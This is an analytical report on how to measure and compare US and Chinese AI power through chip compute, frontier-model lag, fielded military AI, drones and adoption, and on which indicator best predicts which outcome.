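# Measuring national AI power: military systems in service, frontier models and computing power

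## Three measures that give three answers

National AI power is a loose term for what a country can do with artificial intelligence, in its economy and in its armed forces, compared with its rivals. Nobody can observe it directly, so analysts who compare the United States and China, the two countries far ahead of the rest, rely on observable indicators. Most of the debate is about three of these. Computing power is the capacity of the specialised AI chips in each country. Model quality is how capable each country's best AI systems are, which analysts often express as the number of months one country trails the other. Military AI is the weapons and software that soldiers use and that rely on machine learning. Armies keep most of that secret, so analysts often count cheap attack drones instead.

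In late 2026 the United States leads China by about seven to one in chips and by perhaps six to eight months in models. China probably leads in drones, though the figures are much less reliable. Officials, legislators and company heads use these comparisons to argue for restricting chip sales to China, for buying more drones, and either for developing AI faster or for slowing it down.

### Models, training and chips

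The AI systems at the centre of the contest are large models, mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a model means setting its parameters. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, code and images and adjusts the parameters step by step until the model predicts the material well. In post-training, the developer has the model attempt tasks, such as repairing a program or solving an equation, and shifts the parameters towards whatever produced the successful attempts. Anyone who has the finished parameters can then run the model on new questions, which is called inference. Training happens once for a given model, but inference happens every time a user asks something or a software agent takes a step, so its cost grows with use.

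The line between training a model and running it has blurred, because post-training, now a large part of the work, involves running the model repeatedly to produce the attempts it is trained on. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the GovAI researcher Zilan Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

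A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable in existence at a given date. The date matters because newer models can quickly push a model down the rankings. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models. At the end of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the same firm's index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

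Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware can run them using the parameters the developer publishes. Many American companies run Chinese open-weight models on American chips. A lead in models is therefore a better measure of who can build them first than of who can use them.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do many of these multiplications at once, and their capacity to do this is called compute. Counting chips would be misleading, since a new one can do several times the work of an old one. *AI chips*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, roughly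 800,000 chips, but the compute it shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

Analysts get round this by converting every chip into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* sets out the conversion. Take the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform (8-bit means that each number takes up eight binary digits, a coarse format that suits AI work), divide it by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so:

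1,000,000 TPUv7 chips × 2.3 = 2.3 million H100e

Epoch calls its H100-equivalent unit (H100e) an imperfect proxy. The unit is based on a chip's specifications on paper, so a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory will do less real work than its H100e figure suggests. This problem is greater when measuring how much AI a country can run at once.

### What counts as military AI

A military AI system in service is a weapon, sensor, vehicle or software tool that relies on machine learning and that an armed force has issued to units able to use it. This definition excludes systems that exist only as prototypes or announced contracts. It also excludes most one-way attack drones, the cheap uncrewed aircraft that destroy themselves on their targets, because a pilot steers them by video until impact. Analysts count these drones anyway, partly because an army can add guidance software to them later.

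Some drones count as military AI because they have automatic target recognition, software that picks out objects such as tanks or trucks in a camera image without a human pointing to them. Ukraine's defence ministry cleared one such drone, the Saker Scout, for use in September 2023, and its developers say it recognises 64 types of Russian equipment. Military AI also includes software used only in headquarters. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is an intelligence-analysis tool. Its models search satellite and drone images for vehicles and launchers, and analysts see the results on a shared map beside other reports. For planning, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge in March 2025, with Scale AI as lead contractor, to help staff officers in the Pacific and European commands draft plans and test them in simulation. At that point Thunderforge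 was a contract for a prototype, so including it in a count of systems in service would have overstated the total.

Equivalent facts about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, are harder to find. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) calls Beijing's military programmes "ultra-secretive" and offers only indirect evidence about them. It reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, which shows demand for chips but not what the PLA has fielded. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) describes a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By that account, the best Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy use and slow response have kept them from wide deployment. If CNAS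 is right, a Chinese model's test scores indicate what the PLA could adopt but are a poor guide to what it has.

### The three figures side by side

The compute figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which gives national shares of the AI compute sold since 2022. Two recent estimates measure the gap between Chinese and American models. In an evaluation published in May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). In November, Tom's Hardware reported a newer Epoch estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and said the gap could reach nine.

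The drone entries are weaker. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced its Drone Dominance Program, a plan to buy more than 300,000 small attack drones by early 2028. Press reports from late 2024 or early 2025 describe a Chinese order to state-owned Poly Technologies for close to a million such drones, with delivery by 2026.

| Measure | United States | China | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10%, including chips China makes itself | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
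| Lag of the best models | in front | six to eight months behind | Tom's Hardware, November 2026; CAISI, May 2026 |
| Small attack drones, ordered or planned | more than 300,000 by early 2028 | close to 1 million by 2026, unconfirmed | Pentagon plan, December 2025; press reports, 2024–25 |

The drone row has older dates than the other rows, and both of its entries are intentions rather than counts of drones delivered. The American number also depends on which announcement is used, since a month before the Pentagon's plan the Army secretary had talked about buying a million drones within two or three years. A Chinese lead is plausible mainly because China already builds most of the world's small civilian drones.

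The rows also use different units. The first is a ratio, the second a length of time and the third a number of objects. There is no way to convert between them, so nobody can say how many months of model lead are equivalent to a sevenfold advantage in chips.

The model row also looks different when analysts express the gap as a difference in scores. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, as The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports. After DeepSeek released a new model in September, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on a different test, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But the Artificial Analysis result from November, 47 points against 65, is a shortfall of more than a quarter. These figures come from different tests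 on different scales, and a small difference in score can correspond to many months of work, so "3%" and "eight months" can both be correct.

### Inputs and outputs, stocks and flows

Much of the confusion over who leads comes from comparing an input for one country with an output for another. Inputs include chips, electricity, money, data and skilled people, while outputs include a model that can do a certain task or a weapon that works. The same thing can be both at different points in the chain. A frontier model is an output of compute and an input to an intelligence-analysis tool, and that tool is an input to what an army achieves with it. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) uses a similar distinction in a scorecard that separates "enablers" of AI leadership from "indicators" of it. It treats hardware and models as capability, finance and energy as the means of scaling that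 capability, and the economy and the military as the places where it turns into power.

People sometimes mistake electricity, an input to AI, for an output. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and commentators often cite this as a reason to expect a Chinese victory. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and, more importantly, that China is short of advanced chips and memory. Spare power makes less efficient chips cheaper to run, but it does not make up for missing chips. The argument is sound as long as chips remain the scarcer input, which could change.

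American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion. Much of the 2025 investment buys data centres and chips that will train and run later models, so its effect could not yet show in the scores of March 2026. The Next Web is therefore too quick to treat the difference in spending, set beside the 2.7% score gap, as a hint that China may have found a way to compete without the spending. The Index also warns that the Chinese figure is probably too low, because databases of private capital leave out state guidance funds.

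A second distinction is between a stock, which is what exists at a given moment, and a flow, which is what a country adds over a period. The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), also the source of the 2.7% figure, gives the world's stock of AI compute as 17.1 million H100e, growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI finds that the flow, measured as the compute in the chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At these rates, a stock figure is out of date within months. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million H100e, more than a tenth of the world stock reported by Stanford that April.

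China's 10% is a cumulative figure, so it roughly measures the country's share of existing compute. Its share of new production looks much smaller. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. If imports also stayed restricted, China's share of existing compute would shrink even as its holdings grew. Smuggled and rented chips complicate this. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, and a company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, but it notes that most frontier developers do not own the ones they use, and it leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total.

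In a long war, monthly production of one-way attack drones may soon matter more than the number in stock on the first day, because each flight uses up a drone.

### Who makes the numbers and who uses them

Epoch AI supplies most of the public figures on compute. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score for each model.

CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes CAISI's remit as covering the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. Bias is an obvious worry when a US government body measures the American lead over a rival, but the alternative is often a developer's own account. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 model about two months behind American models, while CAISI, using some tests that were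 not public, found a gap of eight months.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could break into computer systems, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a news aggregator's summary of a South China Morning Post report. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that a gap that looks narrow on general tests can be wide on a skill that matters to armed forces.

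Two official American reports cover the military side. Since 2000, Congress has required the Pentagon to report every year on China's military power, and that report is the usual starting point for estimates of the PLA's forces. Congress also created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of U.S.-China trade. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the "AI tech stack". According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which cites CNBC, the commission found that the PLA was actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that the gap in computing power remained significant, mainly because of export restrictions.

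JPMorganChase points out that the two governments and the companies all have little incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, which makes measurement difficult for all these bodies.

People often draw opposite conclusions from the same number. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3% figure, thinks China's progress could weaken the effect of American chip restrictions, according to Mint. Several people in Washington told Qian that the restrictions should be tighter, so that the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down comfortably. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, names their "near-frontier performance" as one reason American firms adopt them. The committee also says that much of the apparent progress relies on capabilities taken from American models, and it recommends an American alternative and penalties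 for copying.

In his 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states. By that argument, the lead in months is roughly the time available for safety work. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and none of them had a clear answer.

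## Deciding what the assessment is meant to predict

How large a lead must be to matter depends on what the assessment is meant to predict. Seven months is a long time if the worry is that one country's hackers will get a powerful new tool first, but it hardly matters to a forecast of which economy will be more productive in 2040. A country can also lead in one AI race and trail in another. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five between the two countries, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use.

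Governments mostly want to predict four outcomes: who would win a war over Taiwan in the next two or three years, who will first have AI that can do AI research or break into networks at scale, who could keep competing for a decade or more, and who will gain most economically.

### A war over Taiwan before 2030

The natural measure here is the military AI that each side has in service. The Cipher Brief, an American outlet on national security, made the case in a 2026 article that called China's lag of a few months in models "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint. The argument needs three premises:

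1. Two armed forces at war before 2030 would fight with the equipment and software that their units have now or can get within months.
2. Armed forces need years to turn a new AI capability into an advantage in battle.
3. The side that gets more AI to its units sooner fights better, by enough to affect the result.

Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once both sides have models that are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has operational data and connects them to its command systems.

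Anthropic's *2028* (2026) rejects the premise about years, arguing that a government that controls a model with a new skill in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms can field it "in weeks, not years". The war with Iran offers some evidence for both sides. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which included Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. That was seven months after the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic. But Maven was already in use before Claude was added, and according to a 2024 account of tests, 20 people using it could match a targeting cell of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A force that already has the software, data feeds and trained staff can change the model quickly, but one without them probably does need years.

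AI takes longer to reach weapons than headquarters software. Most military AI works only with a network connection, according to The Cipher Brief, and an enemy would cut that connection early. OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access only through the cloud, so troops cannot build its models into the drones or sensors they carry.

The least supported premise is that fielded AI would affect the result of a war. A war over Taiwan would also depend on ships, submarines, missiles and the American decision whether to fight, and a large lead in AI systems might change none of these. Estes adds that most Pentagon AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system that commanders trust, which a count of systems cannot show. Working out how much AI adds to the rest of a force is a job for net assessment, which compares rivals in a specific conflict.

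### The first AI that can do research or break into networks

The lag between the best models measures this outcome almost directly, because a model either can or cannot do AI research and hacking. Anthropic ranks model intelligence above the other three "fronts" in the contest, which are adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience. It reasons that models improve predictably with more compute, and that better models then help build their successors, so the leader's advantage grows. A country that reaches a dangerous capability first can also use it before its rival has a defence.

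Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure. Anthropic thinks that tightening export controls and stopping distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's outputs, could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures, so its premises deserve more scrutiny than its conclusion.

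Späth also treats the contest between the two countries as a race that the first to finish wins. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* takes the opposite view, that benchmark leads "flip monthly and confer no durable advantage". That describes companies better than countries. Labs often overtake one another, but Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones.

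The weakest step is the claim that a lead in AI helps a country extend that lead. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) compares the largest training runs of 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, 33 times the roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Yet the performance gap between American and Chinese models narrowed that year. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese labs smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. That explanation would still allow the leader to reach a new capability first, since a copier arrives second. But if copying works, the leading country may have the capability to itself for only a few months.

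The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses compute as its indicator for the same outcome. *Why America Wins* argues that chips limit both the size of a training run and the number of experiments a lab can try. The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips and China 15%, and it expects these shares to hold through 2027 because Chinese chipmakers cannot catch up sooner. It also thinks Chinese researchers cannot make up the difference. The group modelled what would happen if a lab's research staff grew a thousandfold and every recruit were as good as the best people alive. Progress sped up only 25 times, because the lab did not have enough chips to test new ideas any faster. On this model, a Chinese advantage in talent of two to four times would make very little difference.

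Even on this theory a national share of chips is the wrong figure, because the outcome depends on how much compute a single project can use. Google, by the group's estimate, has only about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI has 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek has barely 1%. The scenario has China pool two-thirds of its compute in one national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20% of the world total:

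China's pooled project: 15% × 2/3 = 10% of world compute
Leading American project: 15–20% of world compute
Ratio: between 1.5 and 2 to 1

The national ratio of five to one has shrunk to less than half that, which is why the group puts China only three to six months behind. With Epoch AI's newer figure of about 10% for China, the same pooling would leave the American project two to three times as large as the Chinese one.

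The argument depends on when AI begins speeding up its own development, which the group expects in 2027 and 2028. It concedes that if this happens only in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position, with more electricity and perhaps its own advanced chips.

### A contest that lasts

Some analysts think compute decides the long contest as well, because everything else depends on it. Anthropic calls it an essential input on every front, because both training and inference need it. In *America and China*, a November 2026 article in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang describes how American labs use their higher revenue to hire many of the world's best engineers, including researchers from China who come for the pay and the much larger supply of compute. West Point's Modern War Institute argues that such resources matter more than discoveries because algorithms cross borders quickly through publications,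 open models and people who change jobs, so the advantage goes to whoever can build on an idea and field the result first. But the institute counts talent and the organisational capacity to adopt AI alongside compute, and it thinks the United States is less dominant in those two areas than its reputation suggests.

The theory's weakest premise is that the chip ratio will last. To predict who will be able to replace their chips in ten years, an analyst needs to know who can make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, because current stocks are a poor guide. The AI Futures Project thinks China could produce significant quantities of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, or only in the late 2030s if the United States restricts equipment and components as well. Idle chips are another problem. The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US' AI boom,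 the joke cuts both ways* mentions surplus data centres in China and low use of the country's existing computing capacity.

Luong offers a rival to Anthropic's theory of staying power, based on adoption in industry rather than compute. Chinese labs publish cheap open-weight models, and factories, warehouses and robot makers put them to use. This produces specialised data about physical work, which improves the next models. Export controls on training chips do little to stop this, because running a small open model takes far less compute than training a large one. Luong says only that the advantage "may" compound, and Qian gives reasons to doubt that it will. Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data with each other, and China's industry for preparing post-training data is much less developed than America's.

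### Economic gain and Ding's diffusion argument

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known case that invention is the wrong thing to measure. In his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's innovation capacity, or its ability to produce advances new to the world, from its diffusion capacity, or its ability to spread those advances through the economy.

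The argument rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, which Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* describes as one that keeps improving, finds uses in many industries and depends on further inventions in those industries. Electricity, for example, raised productivity once manufacturers had reorganised their factories around it. If AI is like this, most of the gain will go to the country that adopts it most widely, wherever it was invented. Ding's main historical case is 1870 to 1914, when the United States grew faster than Britain and Germany. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American industry rather than to a lead in the newest sectors, electricity and chemicals. He also notes that analysts overrated the Soviet Union after the Second World War because they judged it by its inventions.

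To compare innovation capacity with diffusion capacity, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, into a group for each and averaged each country's ranks within each group. China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9, but its average for diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. By this measure, China is weaker than one would expect from its best laboratories.

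In Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, Harvard economist Jason Furman suggests that most of the economy may not need the best model. He compares the leading labs to makers of ever faster cars. Top speed matters to racing drivers, and the best model matters in cybersecurity and some research, but other users can get by with much less.

The questionable premise in Ding's argument is that AI will spread as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did. He expects a decades-long "diffusion marathon", as the South China Morning Post put it in an interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026). If AI systems can soon adapt themselves to each industry, the inventor's head start might last long enough to matter. Ding also told the senators that his claim concerned economic growth and applied less to military power, where it may be right to put innovation first,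 although a military can be the first to field a system and still fail to spread it through its branches. Anthropic, which takes the other side, concedes much of Ding's point when it accepts that China could overcome a deficit in models by putting near-frontier AI into its economy and security services faster.

### Five tests for an indicator

Each of these theories can be right and still leave an analyst with a poor indicator. Five tests help to sort them.

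Whether an indicator tracks the outcome depends on the premises above, and some popular indicators fail this test immediately. For example, Qian disputes the common claim that China has an advantage in data. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, he argues, and labs in both countries pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet.

An indicator is useful for prediction only if it changes before the outcome does. How fast it changes is a separate matter. In 2023 Ding and two co-authors wrote that China trailed by years in large language models, and within three years the estimates had come down to months. Diffusion indicators barely changed in that time. Ding counted 29 Chinese universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020–21, against 159 American ones. A later count for 2023–24, using the same criterion, gives 38 Chinese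 and 150 American universities. The later count comes from a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika presents in Russian.

Outsiders can test a model once its developer releases it. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not made public, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than the published one.

Adoption figures are especially easy to fake or game. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* reports that China's State Council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% uptake by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also relays a claim by Baidu that 81% of Chinese companies already use agents, software that carries out tasks by itself, in core production and management. Baidu sells AI, so it benefits from a high figure, and officials with a target to meet have strong reason to believe it. Such numbers can also hide poor integration.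 According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, media reported a rapid rollout in hospitals and local government after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, but analysts later found that many institutions had bought stand-alone machines and never connected them to their own software.

Experts can disagree about which country leads even on adoption, Ding's preferred measure, because the ranking depends on how it is measured. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* converts these shares into about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones, so China has a lower adoption rate but 2.6 times as many users. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 had found the two regions level, at 56% and 57%. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, said in October 2026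 that China was far ahead in adoption. The *Foreign Affairs* essay says the United States is, but it relies on several of the same indicators as Ding, so it is not independent support for him.

The table applies the tests to the three main measures, and to drones and adoption.

| Measure | Outcome it tracks best | How early it moves | What outsiders can see | How someone could distort it | Same meaning in both countries? |
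|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in service | War in the next two or three years | Late | Some American systems, few Chinese ones | Present a prototype as fielded, or hide a fielded system | No, because secrecy and definitions differ |
| Small attack drones | The same war, if it lasts for months | Late for stocks, earlier for factory output | Plans and some orders | Present an order as a stock | Partly, since pilots steer most of them and some have targeting software |
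| Lag of the best models | First AI to do research or hack | Early for hacking, very early for the economy | Released models, but not those in use inside labs | Train on the test questions, or distil a rival's model | Mostly, if both countries' models take the same tests |
| Compute | The same, and the long contest if the count includes chipmaking | Before the models that the chips will train | Sales, but few smuggled or rented chips | Buy through front companies | Partly, because one country may pool its chips or leave them idle |
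| Adoption | Economic gain | Years before productivity rises | Surveys that disagree | Report shallow use as deep use | Poorly, because totals and shares point in opposite directions |

Military AI in service is the measure most directly tied to war, but it is also the hardest to observe. Compute is much easier to observe, but several uncertain steps separate it from every outcome except the development of the first AI that can do research. Reweighting the columns does not remove this trade-off, so an analyst should first choose which outcome to predict and then accept the weaknesses of the measure that suits it.

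### The same analyst, asked about 2027 and 2035

Suppose a defence ministry asks an analyst, in late 2026, which country would have the AI advantage in a 2027 conflict over Taiwan. Nearly everything the two forces could use is already with their units or on a production line, so the analyst should look at systems in service, the units that have trained with them and monthly drone output. Model scores matter somewhat for hacking, because a unit can use a new model soon after its release. The analyst can ignore AI adoption across the civilian economy.

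Now the ministry asks about 2035. Most of today's software will be gone and today's drones will be obsolete. The current order of the best models is nearly worthless as evidence, since a lag of six to eight months in 2026 leaves time for the order to change many times over. Shares of compute also lose their value, and this can be worked out. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year, by Stanford's figures:

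Share of the end-2027 stock that existed at the end of 2026: 1 / 3.3 ≈ 30%
Share of the end-2034 stock that existed at the end of 2026, if growth slows to a doubling each year: 1 / 2⁸ ≈ 0.4%

So today's holdings are some guide to 2027 and almost none to 2035. For the later date, the analyst should follow what builds up slowly: China's progress in making advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, the enforcement of American controls on both, and the depth of AI adoption in each economy. The AI Futures Project expects enforcement to determine whether the American lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or lasts beyond 2035. China's own plan aims for a full AI economy by 2035. American Affairs suggests that Beijing's preference for applications may be a sincere and well-founded judgment about where the gains will fall in the medium to long term, rather than a way of settling for second place.

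This choice would change if AI begins to do AI research by 2028 and the leader's advantage then grows as Anthropic expects, because the frontier lead in that year could matter more for 2035 than chip factories or adoption. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's whole effect on geopolitics depends on whether more compute keeps producing better models up to superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field. Many leaders of the labs think this could happen in three to five years, but other researchers doubt it. The analyst cannot settle that dispute, but the answer about 2035 should give a probability that AI research is automated early and list the measures that would count in each case.

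## Counting military AI systems in service

To answer the question about 2027, the ministry's analyst needs to know how much military AI each side's units already have. Neither country publishes a register, so the analyst has to decide what counts as one system, collect sources, judge how far each system has moved from announcement to use, and allow for what the sources miss. Counts usually go wrong because they include systems that have been announced but not fielded, or because they add together things of different kinds.

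### What one system is

A military AI system in service must rely on machine learning and have been issued to a unit. To check the first condition, the analyst can ask whether the system would still do its main job without its trained model. A drone that keeps following a truck after its pilot loses the video link could not do so without its model, so it meets the condition, whereas a truck with a voice assistant in the cab could still drive and does not. To count as issued, the system must have left the factory and the depot, and the unit must have trained operators and the data, network links and spare parts that the system needs.

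A weapon does not count as AI here just because it is automated. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without anyone approving the shot. It meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. But it was built around radar and fixed rules, so it is not counted.

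The analyst must also choose whether to count types of system, individual copies, units equipped or people using them. An army with 50 copies each of 20 guided drones has 20 times as many types as an army with 10,000 copies of one drone, but a tenth as many aircraft. Counting copies suits weapons, because each can be in a different place or be destroyed separately, but it does not suit software.

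### From announcement to use

A system passes through five stages, and different evidence shows that it has reached each one.

| Stage | What has happened | Typical evidence | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A government or company has shown the system, or an army has asked for bids | Speeches, trade fairs, requests for proposals | Counting a wish or a display model |
| Ordered | A buyer has signed a contract | Award notices, budget documents | Counting the planned quantity |
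| Delivered | The maker has handed over working copies | Acceptance records, photographs of depots | Counting stock that nobody has trained on |
| Issued to units | Trained operators hold the system and can run it | Exercise reports, unit newspapers, training budgets | Taking one trial unit for the whole force |
| Used in operations | A unit has used it against a real opponent or on a real patrol | Footage, wreckage, official accounts | Taking a single use for routine use |

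Only the last two stages meet the definition of "in service". The earlier stages are worth recording in separate columns because they show which systems may enter service next.

The number of systems can fall steeply between announcement and delivery. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but press reports suggest that only hundreds had been delivered by the deadline. Counting the announced systems as already in service would have overstated the total by about a factor of ten.

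### What each source can show

Budgets cover the early stages of acquiring military AI. The Pentagon's request for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year shows that it intends to buy them, but not which systems work. Budget lines also miss AI bought as part of a larger purchase, such as recognition software in a new aircraft. China publishes little more than an annual total for defence, so its budget reveals almost nothing about the PLA's AI.

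Military parades show that equipment exists, but they are weak evidence for counting AI systems in service. Beijing's parade in September 2025 focused on uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Chinese officers had said that everything on show was in active service. Even if that is true, a spectator cannot see whether the combat aircraft carry the software that would let them fly with crewed jets, or how many squadrons have them. The army also chooses what to parade, and it has reasons both to impress foreigners and to hide its best equipment.

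Exercises are better evidence, since a unit has to operate the system. They are still biased towards success, because commanders can write the scenario in advance and state media choose which parts to film. Combat footage has a similar bias, since armies release footage of hits but seldom of misses. It also rarely shows whether a pilot or the software steered a drone in its last seconds. There is almost no combat footage from China, as the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. A count limited to systems used in combat would therefore put the United States far ahead of China, regardless of what the PLA has issued to its units.

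The Pentagon's yearly report on China's military draws on intelligence that outsiders lack. The latest edition, which Breaking Defense (2025) describes as 100 pages long, came out in December 2025. The Military Reading Room, a newsletter on military history and strategy, points out that this edition mostly covers 2024 and that a classified version exists. For a count in late 2026, the public edition is about two years out of date. In the passage on AI quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the Pentagon assesses that Beijing expects the next "revolution in military affairs" when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing, which the PLA calls "intelligentized" warfare. This is good evidence of China's priorities, but it does not help to fill in the "issued" row.

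The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report on 18 November 2026, so its evidence is more recent. Its main AI chapter covers the Chinese supply chain from silicon wafers to model parameters. *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية* (2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, SANA, describes the commission's military findings in detail. By that account, PLA exercises in 2026 included crewed and uncrewed systems working together, AI that recognised targets and divided them among weapons, and software to support commanders' decisions. China also exhibited several uncrewed systems that year, including the Atlas drone swarm, autonomous underwater vehicles and the Jiutian, a large aircraft that can launch and coordinate small drones.

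The exercises suggest that some units can use AI for targeting and command, but they do not show how many. The evidence here shows only that the exhibited systems have been announced, so an analyst should not count the Jiutian as fielded just because it appeared in the same report as the exercises.

The Commission studies the security effects of trade with China, so it has a reason to look for military uses of American technology. Ta Nea's *Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia για οπλικά συστήματα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026) reports the Commission's judgement that Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, remain inferior to those of Nvidia and AMD, which would explain the PLA's interest in American chips. Some evidence of that interest comes from a study of the PLA's requests to suppliers.

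### The PLA's shopping list

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has collected PLA notices inviting companies to bid for work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of these notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The researchers selected these from a larger set of procurement documents using AI keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The model also translated the notices into English, and the researchers checked a sample of its work by hand. They then read a large subset themselves, looking for notices related to command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

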